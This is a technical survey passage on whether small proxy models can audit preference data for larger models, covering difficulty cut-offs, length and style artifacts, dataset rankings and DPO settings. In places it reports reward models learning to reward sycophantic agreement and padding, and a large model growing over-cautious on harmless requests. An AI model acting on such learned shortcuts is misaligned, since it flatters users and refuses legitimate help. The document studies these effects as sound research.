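Gao and colleagues tested whether the cut-off depends on model size by training Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla-7k. They sorted the pairs from easiest to hardest by validation loss, trained the models on different shares of the data, and used the reward model ArmoRM to score the models' answers. They ran this ten times for each size, fitted a parabola to the results, and took its peak as the best share. The peak was at 64% for the smallest model, 71% for the middle one and 81% for the largest.

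Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and the 3B and 14B models rank them identically by difficulty. The 3B model performs best when trained on the easiest 6,400 pairs, and the 14B model on the easiest 8,100. A developer who audits the data with the 3B model and applies its cut-off would discard 3,600 pairs, including 1,700 that the 14B model could have used. The 14B model would lose 21% of its useful data even though the rank correlation is 1.

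The table compares this with the opposite case, in which the 3B model's ranking is unrelated to the 14B model's, so the selection is effectively random.

| 3B and 14B rankings | Share of pairs kept | Usable pairs discarded | Pairs kept that are too hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 64% | 1,700 | 0 |
| Identical | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 64% | 2,916 | 1,216 |
| Unrelated | 81% | 1,539 | 1,539 |

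A perfect ranking of pairs by difficulty, with a cut-off that is too strict, discards more usable pairs than removing the right number at random. But it also removes all the pairs that are too hard, while random removal misses most of them.

The exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the trend. They come from one dataset of about 7,000 pairs and one family of models, and they depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Using more of the data also means training for longer, so a larger model would also peak later if it learned more slowly. Gao and colleagues found that changing the learning rate for Mistral-7B didn't delay the decline, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they report no such check for the three Qwen models. The best share rises by about 8 percentage points each time the model doubles in size. If that continued, it would reach 100% at around 70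 billion parameters, which can't be right if a substantial number of the labels are wrong, so the curve presumably flattens.

In their appendix, Gao and colleagues also check whether the models agree on which pairs are easy, using each model's own cut-off. They find that pairs that are easy for a smaller model tend to be easy for a larger one, and that pairs that are hard for a larger model tend to be hard for a smaller one. Some of this agreement is unavoidable. If the 3B model counts 63.7% of the pairs as easy and the larger model counts 81.3%, at least 71% of the 3B model's easy pairs must also be easy for the larger model, even if the two rankings are as different as possible. The pairs that are hard for the larger model are a better test. By chance, only 36% of them would also be hard for the 3B model, so a much higher figure would be evidence that the two models rank the pairs similarly.

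The T5-base cut-off on UltraFeedback may have been wrong in the same way. It removed 44% of the pairs, but after training, Mistral-7B's predictions differed from the labels on only about 28% of held-out pairs. If the training pairs were similar, the cut-off removed at least 10,000 pairs whose labels Mistral-7B could have predicted correctly.

Model size probably matters most for pairs near the cut-off, since the examples from Gao and colleagues suggest that these tend to be difficult, while those at the bottom are more often mislabelled. When Deng and colleagues trained models only on pairs with strongly negative margins, the loss fell as fast as it did on pairs with strongly positive ones. On pairs with margins close to zero, it fell more slowly and stayed higher. The models could therefore learn consistent preferences from the strongly negative pairs, though mostly the wrong ones, and a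 larger model would presumably learn them too.

This suggests using the small model to remove only the pairs at the very bottom of its ranking, and setting the exact cut-off by the target's performance. Gao and colleagues recommend choosing the share of data by testing the trained model on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2. If training goes from the easiest pairs to the hardest, a developer can estimate the best cut-off roughly from a single run by saving copies of the target along the way and testing each one.

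### Training larger models on a 3B model's choices

Gao and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs that a 3-billion-parameter model had ranked by difficulty. This helped moderately, though slightly less than using the 7B model's own ranking. They conclude that smaller models can be useful for selecting pairs, but that selection works better when it is tailored to the model being trained.

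The smaller benefit may come from using a different model rather than a smaller one, since another 7B model might have done no better than the 3B model. *Data-DPO* (2026) describes a case where both models were the same size, although it involves images and instructions instead of preference pairs. The method normally scores training data with the target model, a version of the image-and-text model LLaVA. The researchers replaced the target with a copy that had already trained on a random 5% of the data, and concluded that scores from such a copy may not reflect what the original model needs. Gao and colleagues' experiment would need a third ranking, from a different 7B model, to isolate the effect of size.

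Deng and colleagues had more success with a 3B proxy. Their method works as follows:

1. Train Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 pairs picked at random from the dataset.
2. Use it to calculate an implicit reward margin for every pair, and use Skywork-Reward to calculate a second margin.
3. Convert each margin m to a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the label is right. Margins below a lower limit L count as 0, those above an upper limit U count as 1, and the rest become (m − L)/(U − L).
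4. Combine the two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and train the target on the pairs with the highest result.

The formula for combining them is

P = p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) )

If both probabilities are 0.9, the result is 0.99, but if one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, the result is 0.5. A pair therefore ranks near the top only if neither source gives it a low probability.

The full method uses Skywork-Reward, which is as large as most of the targets, so it isn't a small-model audit. But Deng and colleagues also tested each margin separately, which shows what the 3B model can do alone. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B: a base model fine-tuned only on public instruction data, and Meta's finished Instruct model. One dataset was UltraFeedback. The other, Llama-UltraFeedback, uses the same prompts with new responses from the Instruct model, ranked by a reward model. The table gives length-controlled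 win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Each selection has 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data.

| Target and dataset | Random 10% | 3B margins | Skywork-Reward margins | Both | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, UltraFeedback | 12.3% | 19.3% | 16.6% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.7% | 29.7% | 26.3% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | 11.6% | 18.9% | 21.1% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
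| Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback | 31.5% | 33.7% | 35.1% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

The 3B model's choices beat a random tenth in all four cases and the full dataset in three. On the original UltraFeedback, they also beat the choices of the larger Skywork-Reward, and adding Skywork-Reward's margins improved the win rate by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. This is good evidence that a proxy less than half the target's size can find useful pairs after training on very little data. The comparison doesn't include the 8B targets' own margins, so it doesn't measure how much was lost by using the smaller proxy.

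Keeping only the best tenth is also easier than finding the right cut-off. Both the 3B and the 14B Qwen models could use well over half of Argilla-7k, so the top tenth of the ranking should be safe for either. A developer who wants to keep most of a dataset has to decide which pairs in the middle to keep, and models of different sizes are more likely to disagree about those.

The 3B model's margins can fail even when the model being trained is the same size. In another experiment, Deng and colleagues used these margins to select 2,000 pairs for training Llama-3.2-3B and had GPT-4 judge the results.

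| Dataset | Lowest margins | Random | Highest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 19.8% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 32.0% | 84.3% | 92.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 37.0% | 82.9% | 89.8% |

The pairs with the lowest margins were much worse than random pairs on every dataset, but those with the highest margins were also worse than random on the Reddit summaries. The proxy was more reliable at finding harmful pairs than at finding the best ones, which favours using it to remove data rather than to pick a small training set.

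These results seem to contradict those of Qi and colleagues, who had more success with the UltraFeedback pairs that had the smallest implicit reward gaps. A possible explanation is that their scoring model had learned its preferences from other data, whereas Deng and colleagues' proxy had trained on a sample of the dataset it was scoring. The targets and training settings also differed, but this explanation fits the weak correlation between the 3B model's margins and Skywork-Reward's. It suggests that a developer should train the proxy on the dataset in question, even if only on a small sample.

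Deng and colleagues' largest target model was Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, which they trained on pairs selected with both margins. Its length-controlled win rate was only 0.2 points higher with the selected tenth than with the full dataset, compared with 6.5 points higher for the 7-billion-parameter version. Without length control, the gains were closer, at 2.9 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 5.5 for the smaller one. We would expect the gain to shrink if larger models can learn from more of the pairs that a small model rejects, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

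## Do artifacts found with a small model also shape a larger one?

A small model can show that length or formatting predicts the labels in a dataset, but the larger target model may not rely on the same pattern, because it can learn more of what annotators valued. The larger model may also rely on patterns that the small model can't detect, and the audit would miss these.

Small models could plausibly miss sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. Length is easy to detect, but to learn that annotators reward agreement, a model has to infer what the user believes and whether the response endorses it. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) describe in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* how a reward model learns to reward agreement if most of the chosen responses agree with the user, and then misranks pairs in which the better response disagrees.

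| What happens | Small-model audit | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Both models exploit the artifact | Finds it | Changing only the artifact shifts both models' scores by a similar amount |
| The larger model outgrows it | Finds it, but overstates the danger | The shift shrinks as models grow, with the same data and training |
| Only the larger model detects it | Misses it | Changing only the artifact shifts the larger model's scores but not the smaller one's |

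### Changing the artifact and nothing else

Ordinary accuracy can't provide this evidence, because a model that relies on an artifact is still right whenever the artifact points to the right answer. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared next to the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Models trained without such notes chose it on 12% to 16%. With the note removed, the models trained with notes still averaged 72% to 78% accuracy, so a developer who tested them only that way would have had little reason to worry.

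The models followed the note more often when it had been more reliable in training. On a set of science questions, Qwen3-8B followed a misplaced note 5% of the time if the note had been right in half of the training examples, and 95% of the time if it had always been right. The model could answer about nine in ten of these questions without any note, but this knowledge seems to have protected it only when the note had been right half the time in training.

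Most of these experiments used instruction data, but one used DPO, with the correct letter as the chosen response and a wrong letter as the rejected one. After this training, a misplaced note led the model to score the wrong letter highest on 81% of questions when the DPO constant β was 0.05, and on 62% when it was 0.1. Single letters are far simpler than real responses, and Jia and Wu didn't vary model size. The method is the useful part for an audit, and a developer could apply it to both a proxy and a target model.

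For ordinary preference data, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the suspected artifact. In one of their tasks, for example, they make a tie by removing the emojis from a response. They measure reliance as

E = (1/N) Σ m_n², where m_n = r(x_n, y_A) − r(x_n, y_B)

Here m_n is the difference between the rewards of the two responses in tie n, and N is the number of ties. A model that ignores the artifact scores zero. The measure needs no preference labels, but someone has to check that the two responses in each tie are equally good. To compare a small model with a large one, a developer would have to divide E by the average squared difference on ordinary pairs, because the two models' rewards may be on different scales. Moya and colleagues tested only one language model, with 1 billion parameters,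 so their results can't show a trend with size.

### Halving the length of Mistral-7B's answers

The clearest sign that a small model's finding can matter for a larger one comes from SHP, the dataset of Reddit comments. After experiments with T5-base had shown that length helps predict the votes, Zhang and colleagues removed every pair in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, leaving 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. They then trained Mistral-7B with DPO on the filtered data and compared it with a version trained on all the pairs.

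The average answer length fell from 108.8 words to 56.6. Reward accuracy stayed about the same, and preference accuracy fell by only 0.11 points. Changing the lengths in the data therefore shortened the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is much larger than T5-base.

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how the artifact's strength changes with model size. They trained only one size of target, and they measured the artifact in bits for T5-base and in words for Mistral-7B, which aren't comparable. The same filter might shorten a 1-billion-parameter model's answers by 80 words and a 70-billion-parameter model's by 10, and the result for Mistral-7B would be the same. Measuring the trend would require training several models from one family, each on both versions of the data.

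The experiment also lacked a comparison with 110,000 pairs picked at random. Removing 45% of the data usually means fewer training steps, which leaves the model closer to its starting point and could account for some of the shortening. A drop of nearly half seems too large for this to explain all of it, but the experiment can't rule that out.

The stable accuracy is a little surprising, since length alone had given T5-base more than half of the information it could get from the full text. Mistral-7B may still have learned the pattern from the remaining pairs, which still differ in length by up to a factor of two. Or it may have found other features that predict the same votes, which would mean that it depended less on length to begin with.

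### Style bias from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a much more direct comparison. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters to predict votes on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. On held-out pairs from the same source, they checked how often each model chose the longer answer and how often it chose the one with more Markdown formatting. They summarized the results with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

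For example, suppose the order of the answers is random and the longer one wins 60% of the votes. The phi coefficient between votes and length is then 0.2. If a model chooses the longer answer in 75% of pairs, its coefficient is 0.5, so it relies on length more than the voters did.

The WorldPM models relied on style more than the voters did. Their dependence on both length and Markdown tended to fall as the models grew and saw more data, but it stayed above the level in the votes. There is no reason to expect it to fall below that level, because a model that predicted every vote perfectly would have the same coefficient as the votes. If voters favour padding, a better model will learn to favour it too.

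The order of learning helps explain the excess. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had won. Accuracy on the first group then stayed fairly level, while accuracy on the second rose slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data. A proxy's small size and its small training sample will therefore each tend to exaggerate length bias.

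Moya and colleagues cite theoretical work that seems to suggest the opposite. In that work, a model keeps relying on a spurious feature even with unlimited data from the same source. But the theory assumes a simple model with a fixed set of features. A large network can also learn better features as it trains, which may be why its dependence on style declined.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary Qwen2.5 models, without the 15 million forum pairs, on three preference datasets: HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback, and a collection of about 800,000 pairs from a project called RLHFlow. This is closer to what an audit needs to know, because the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models learned from the same preference data. The researchers report each reward model's accuracy with and without style control, which adjusts its score for a pair as follows:

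R = aD + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + b₃z₃ + b₄z₄

D is the difference between the two rewards, and z₁ to z₄ are the relative differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. a and b are the weights that best predict the labels in the test set. If a reward model consistently overvalues long answers, for example, a negative weight on length can cancel the error.

The table shows three tests designed to mislead reward models. The rejected responses have subtle flaws in RewardBench's hard chat section, contain inserted factual errors in RM-Bench's chat section, and are well written but wrong or off topic in OffsetBias.

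| Test | Training data | 7B | 7B, style-controlled | 72B | 72B, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, hard chat | HelpSteer2 | 62.5% | 81.3% | 69.4% | 84.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | UltraFeedback | 61.5% | 77.5% | 75.7% | 84.5% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | RLHFlow | 66.0% | 81.5% | 74.1% | 84.2% |
| RM-Bench, chat | HelpSteer2 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 81.0% |
| RM-Bench, chat | UltraFeedback | 57.4% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
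| RM-Bench, chat | RLHFlow | 57.0% | 82.2% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| OffsetBias | HelpSteer2 | 63.8% | 78.9% | 76.3% | 83.1% |
| OffsetBias | UltraFeedback | 73.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 87.3% |
| OffsetBias | RLHFlow | 73.5% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 87.9% |

Style control raised accuracy by an average of 17.6 points for the smaller model and 7.8 for the larger one, and the smaller model gained more in all nine comparisons. It cut the larger model's average lead from 13.6 points to 3.8, so most of that model's advantage on these tests came from being less affected by misleading style. On RM-Bench with UltraFeedback, the two models had the same accuracy with style control.

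These gains reflect more than bias. The weights come from the test labels, so style control can help even a model with no style preference if style predicts the labels in that test. A less accurate model also has more room to improve. But the uncontrolled scores support the same conclusion, because the 7-billion-parameter model was close to chance on RM-Bench while the larger one was right on 71% to 78% of pairs. The larger model still gained between 3 and 15 points from style control, so the problem was smaller but not gone.

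The HelpSteer2 rows suggest that a small model's bias doesn't always come from the preference labels. Length hardly correlates with helpfulness grades in that dataset, yet the smaller model trained on it scored only 51.9% on RM-Bench and gained 26 points from style control. Its preference for style may have come from the language model itself, or from training on only about 7,000 pairs. A developer who saw a similar bias in a proxy could easily blame the labels. Testing the feature alone, as in the T5-base test with word counts, avoids some of this confusion because it measures what the labels contain rather than the proxy's own bias.

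Style bias depends on training data as well as model size, and more data can make up for a smaller model. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained first on the 15 million forum pairs and then on HelpSteer2, scored 82.4% on OffsetBias without style control, while the 72-billion-parameter model trained without the forum pairs scored 76.3%. On RM-Bench, the larger model did better, scoring 77.5% compared with 65.1% for the smaller one.

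Ferrao and colleagues also found that their smaller model depended more on style than the larger one. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the effect of length or formatting measured in a small model is more like an upper limit on the effect in a larger one than a forecast of it.

### Why a less biased model can look no better

On tests designed to mislead reward models, the loss of all three WorldPM models fell steadily with more training data. On six tests with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and coding, only the largest model improved throughout. On tests of people's or GPT-4's preferences, the loss of all three models quickly stopped falling or even rose, and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did not differ notably.

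Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. As the models grew and were trained on more data, they became more neutral about length and formatting, while many of the raters did not. A model that stops rewarding padding will agree less often with raters who like it, so its measured accuracy can fall even when the model has improved. With style control, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on LMArena votes but remained slightly behind on GPT-4's labels.

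The models trained on UltraFeedback show the same effect on a small scale. On GPT-4's labels for helpfulness, the smaller model scored 75.62% and the larger one 75.60%, so having ten times as many parameters seemed to make no difference. With style control, the larger model did better, scoring 79.8% against 78.4%.

However, style can't fully explain why more training data didn't lower the loss. On the carefully checked HelpSteer2, style control barely changed the results, and more data still didn't help. Nor did it help on the other two tests after style control, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Disagreement among annotators may limit what any model can achieve. The models were also trained on StackExchange votes, so they may have become better at predicting preferences that the test raters didn't share.

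How people judge the final answers matters for the same reason. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each prompt and let WorldPM models pick the best one. The models picked shorter answers as they were trained more, and the largest model picked shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one. The largest model's picks scored clearly higher on Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose judge is told to value conciseness. AlpacaEval's judge is not told this, and its scores followed length so closely that the difference between the two models' picks was hard to see until the researchers controlled for length.

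Held-out labels from the same dataset can be misleading when a developer checks an audit at a larger size. Suppose an audit with T5-base finds a length artifact, and a large reward model then scores no better than a small one on those labels. The larger model may have the same bias, or it may rely less on length and lose accuracy because the held-out labels contain the artifact too. To distinguish these cases, the developer needs test pairs in which length doesn't predict the answer.

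Such pairs can be harder to find than they seem. In a coding test that Wang and colleagues used, Claude 3 Haiku's correct answers were mostly the shorter ones, with a correlation of −0.62 between length and correctness. They had to exclude that model's answers because a reward model could have scored well by preferring short code.

### What a small model can't detect

The six tests with verifiable answers are the best evidence that small models fail to learn some patterns in preference data. With more training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of the six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The largest model improved on all six. All three trained on the same forum votes, so the votes contained information about which answers were correct, but the smaller models mostly failed to learn it.

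Developers want the model to learn correctness, but nothing about this process favours desirable patterns. A small proxy would also miss an artifact that takes similar understanding to recognize. Agreement with a user's mistaken belief could be one, since a small model may lack the knowledge to recognize the mistake. This is an inference from the results on correctness, because the style measurements in *WorldPM* cover only length and Markdown.

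One result from the same models is closer to an example. On a test of harmlessness, more training lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, had little further effect on the 7-billion-parameter one, and raised the loss of the largest. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because of growing caution about requests that look dangerous but aren't, such as a question about weapons in a video game. If they are right, a developer who had trained only the smallest model would have expected more data to help, but it made the largest model worse.

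A proxy can still test for a subtle artifact if another model detects it first. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a model such as GPT-4 to extract features that simple rules can't capture, like humour. For sycophancy, a capable model could mark whether each response agrees with the user, and T5-base could then learn from those marks alone, as it did from word counts.

This still wouldn't show whether the target model learns to reward agreement. To test that, a developer could keep a response the same and change only the user's stated opinion in the prompt. If the target gives the response a higher reward when the user agrees with it, the target has learned the artifact. Repeating the test on models of several sizes from one family would show whether the effect appears only in the larger ones.

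### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Removing an artifact can have disappointing results even when the audit is right and the artifact matters to the target model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that when training no longer rewards one bias, the model may shift to another that is correlated with it.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on prompts from UltraFeedback, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. To discourage long answers, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

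R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ n / 100

Here n is the number of tokens in the response and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each. The table compares λ = 0 with λ = 8.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
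| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage. Without the length penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty was the cause, not reinforcement learning in general. Lamparth and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they add words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

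However, confidence rose by only 0.04, while factual accuracy fell by 15 points. Some of that fall may come directly from shorter answers, which leave the model less room to work towards the right fact. In that case, the penalty lowered accuracy without causing much of a shift from one bias to another. Either way, a developer who measured only length would have considered the penalty a success.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no score computed on a fixed set of audit responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or removes too much, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. This is because training moves the model towards responses that may be rare in the audit set. Their proof describes four situations with the same audit data and reward but different starting models, and the same correction succeeds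 in some and does harm in others.

They found a practical example in an existing method for removing length bias from rewards. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled the answers to all prompts. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, as a reward model does in use, four of the five ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of those the new bias was stronger than the original. An audit that pools a whole dataset can hide a bias in the same way.

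The same doubt applies to the SHP filter, although the theorem is about corrections to a reward and the filter removed pairs from the data. Zhang and colleagues measured the length of Mistral-7B's new answers and its accuracy on held-out preferences, but didn't report whether the shorter answers were more confident, more agreeable or less often true.

Favouring short answers could favour sycophantic ones, because agreement is correlated with length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. But the length penalty in their training experiment had no significant effect on sycophancy.

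They advise testing any correction on what the model produces afterwards, with at least two different starting models, and recording confidence, sycophancy and correctness as well as length. This doesn't always take a full training run. A developer can sample several answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest reward, and compare the selected answers before and after the correction. But if the reward model in this test is a small proxy, the results from *WorldPM* are a good reason to expect a larger one to select different answers.

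## Do small training runs rank datasets as large runs do?

To choose between preference datasets for a large reward model, a developer can train a small reward model on each one, give all the small models the same test, and pick the dataset whose model scores best. This works if large models trained on the same datasets would score in the same order.

### Four preference datasets at three sizes

Shen and colleagues made this comparison with HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS (a set of votes between chatbot answers) and SafeRLHF (a safety dataset). Their reward models started from OPT (350 million parameters), TinyLlama (1 billion), Llama 2 (7 billion) and the chat version of that Llama 2 model, which had already gone through preference training. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark with separate sections for chat, safety and reasoning.

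UltraFeedback gave the best chat scores at every model size, and SafeRLHF gave the best safety scores. The amount of data mattered less than its source, since 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. A developer who cared about chat or safety could have picked the right dataset using the 350-million-parameter model.

This was an easy test because the datasets differ so much in subject. One would expect a safety dataset to do best on safety questions. On the harder chat questions and the reasoning questions, Shen and colleagues found most of their models too weak for a proper comparison. Choosing between two similar datasets, or between a dataset and a filtered version of it, is harder.

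One of their experiments comes close to that task, and the small model's result was misleading. They kept only pairs whose two responses had a similarity below 0.8 (1 means identical). Training on these high-contrast pairs often gave the smallest model better accuracy than training on the same number of random pairs, but it made little difference for models with at least 1 billion parameters. A developer who had tested this filter only at 350 million parameters would have discarded pairs for little or no gain in a larger model. HH-RLHF also has many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, so a very small proxy might undervalue it for the same reason.

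The *WorldPM* results for HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow are less encouraging. On all three tests designed to mislead reward models, the best dataset at 7 billion parameters was not the best at 72 billion. On RM-Bench's chat section, the order reversed completely, with HelpSteer2 last for the smaller model and first for the larger one.

Controlling for style removed much of the disagreement. RLHFlow was then the best dataset at both sizes on two of the three tests, and on the third the larger model's scores for the three datasets were within 0.7 points of one another. These tests exaggerate the problem because they are designed to penalize style bias. But they show that even a 7-billion-parameter proxy can misrank datasets, so a developer should compare datasets with style controlled.

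### Flipping 30% of the labels

Shen and colleagues also measured how well each dataset withstands label noise. They flipped a random 30% of the labels, retrained, and recorded what share of its best accuracy each model kept on held-out pairs.

| Dataset | OPT, 350M | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 chat, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
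| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

These figures understate the loss, because a model that guesses is right half of the time. Suppose a model is right on 69% of HH-RLHF pairs when trained on the original labels. If it keeps 88.6% of that accuracy, it is right on 61% and has lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 78.9%, it is right on 54% and has lost more than three quarters.

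Even so, accuracy held up surprisingly well given how many labels were wrong. Random flips weaken a pattern without reversing it. If annotators choose response A with probability p, and a share q of the labels is flipped, the recorded label is A with probability p′, where

p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2q)(p − 0.5)

With q = 0.3, a preference of 80% becomes one of 62%. A model that learns this perfectly still chooses A, but with less confidence. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, their reward models' probabilities likewise moved towards 0.5. Consistent errors, such as labels that favour padded responses, can do more harm than random flips, and testing a dataset with random flips doesn't show how much harm consistent errors would do.

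The three models without chat training mostly agree about which datasets are fragile. HH-RLHF loses the most and SafeRLHF the second most at every size. The rank correlation between the 350-million-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models' orderings is 0.8, but a random ordering of four datasets would do at least that well one time in six.

The chat model is an exception. It has the same number of parameters as the other Llama 2 model but keeps 92.7% of its accuracy on HH-RLHF, compared with 78.9% for the other. With the chat model, HH-RLHF is the second most robust dataset instead of the most fragile, and the rank correlation with the smallest model falls to 0.4. This is perhaps partly because the chat model's earlier training included some of HH-RLHF, so it had already learned these annotators' preferences. But it was also more robust on SafeRLHF, so earlier preference training may help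 more generally.

The starting checkpoint can therefore matter as much as model size. A small base model is a questionable proxy for a large chat model. A small chat model might be a better proxy, but Shen and colleagues didn't train any small chat models.

### Settings that work at one size and fail at another

The result of a training run depends on its settings as well as its data. For DPO, the most important settings are the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the model, and the constant β. A proxy can compare datasets fairly only if its settings don't favor some of them over others.

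In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) studied these settings in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset was Dolci-Instruct-DPO, with about 259,000 preference pairs. They trained each size of model with the same nine combinations of learning rate and β, plus some extra ones. They scored each trained model on four chat benchmarks judged by another language model and on seven tests that need no judge, such as school mathematics.

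At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations of settings were 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO with the best settings improved on the starting model by only 176 points, and with the worst settings it made the model worse.

Mahadik and colleagues then ranked the nine shared combinations by chat quality at each model size. The rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were similar, with a correlation of 0.70. The rankings at 4, 8 and 14 billion were also similar to each other, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.82. But every correlation between a smaller model and a larger one was negative, ranging from −0.72 to −0.13. With nine combinations, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 in either direction, so the weakest of these mean little. Still, neither small model helped find good settings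 for the larger ones. On the average of all eleven benchmarks, the best combination at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion.

They also tested which measurements a developer can trust when comparing runs. In the table, "quality" is the average over all eleven benchmarks. The last two columns compare only runs with the same β, because β changes the DPO loss even when the model's answers stay the same.

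| Model size | Agreement between two judges on chat quality | Lower validation loss and higher quality | Higher reward accuracy and higher quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.27 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.98 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Validation loss predicted chat quality poorly. Among all the settings tested at 0.6 billion parameters, the run with the lowest loss had the worst chat quality. On average across the five model sizes, picking the run with the lowest loss missed 62% of the difference in chat quality between the worst and best settings.

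Reward accuracy on the training pairs is more misleading. It ranked the runs almost perfectly at the two smallest sizes but stopped working from 4 billion parameters up, so a developer who had checked it on small models would have had good reason to trust it on larger ones. Each correlation is based on only a few learning rates per value of β, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The two judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, agreed closely about the models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but not about the smallest. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the smallest model's answers may have been too hard to tell apart, and they caution against using very small models as proxies for choosing settings. Answers from models trained on different datasets could differ more than answers from models trained at different learning rates, which would make them easier to judge. Even so, ranking datasets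 by a single judge's assessment of a 0.6-billion-parameter model's answers would be unwise.

This needn't contradict the useful results Shen and colleagues got from a 350-million-parameter model. A reward model only has to score existing answers, whereas a model trained with DPO has to write them, and a small model may write so poorly that better training data makes no visible difference.

### How a fixed setting can make a good dataset look bad

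Researchers who compare datasets usually train on each one with the same settings. If one dataset needs a lower learning rate than another, the choice of a common rate can determine which one ranks higher.

Suppose dataset A leads to a score of 60 at a low learning rate and 50 at a high one, while dataset B leads to 53 and 57. At the low rate, A wins by 7 points. At the high rate, B wins by 7 points. A developer who tunes the rate for each dataset would find that A is better by 3 points. (These scores are invented.)

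Mahadik and colleagues repeated their nine combinations with UltraFeedback instead of Dolci and found that real preference datasets can differ this much in which settings work best. The table gives the best combination for each dataset, judged by all eleven benchmarks. The last two columns show how much worse the results are when one dataset's best settings are used for the other, on a scale where 0 is the best of the nine results and 1 is the worst.

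| Model size | Best for Dolci (learning rate, β) | Best for UltraFeedback (learning rate, β) | Dolci's settings used on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback's settings used on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
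| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

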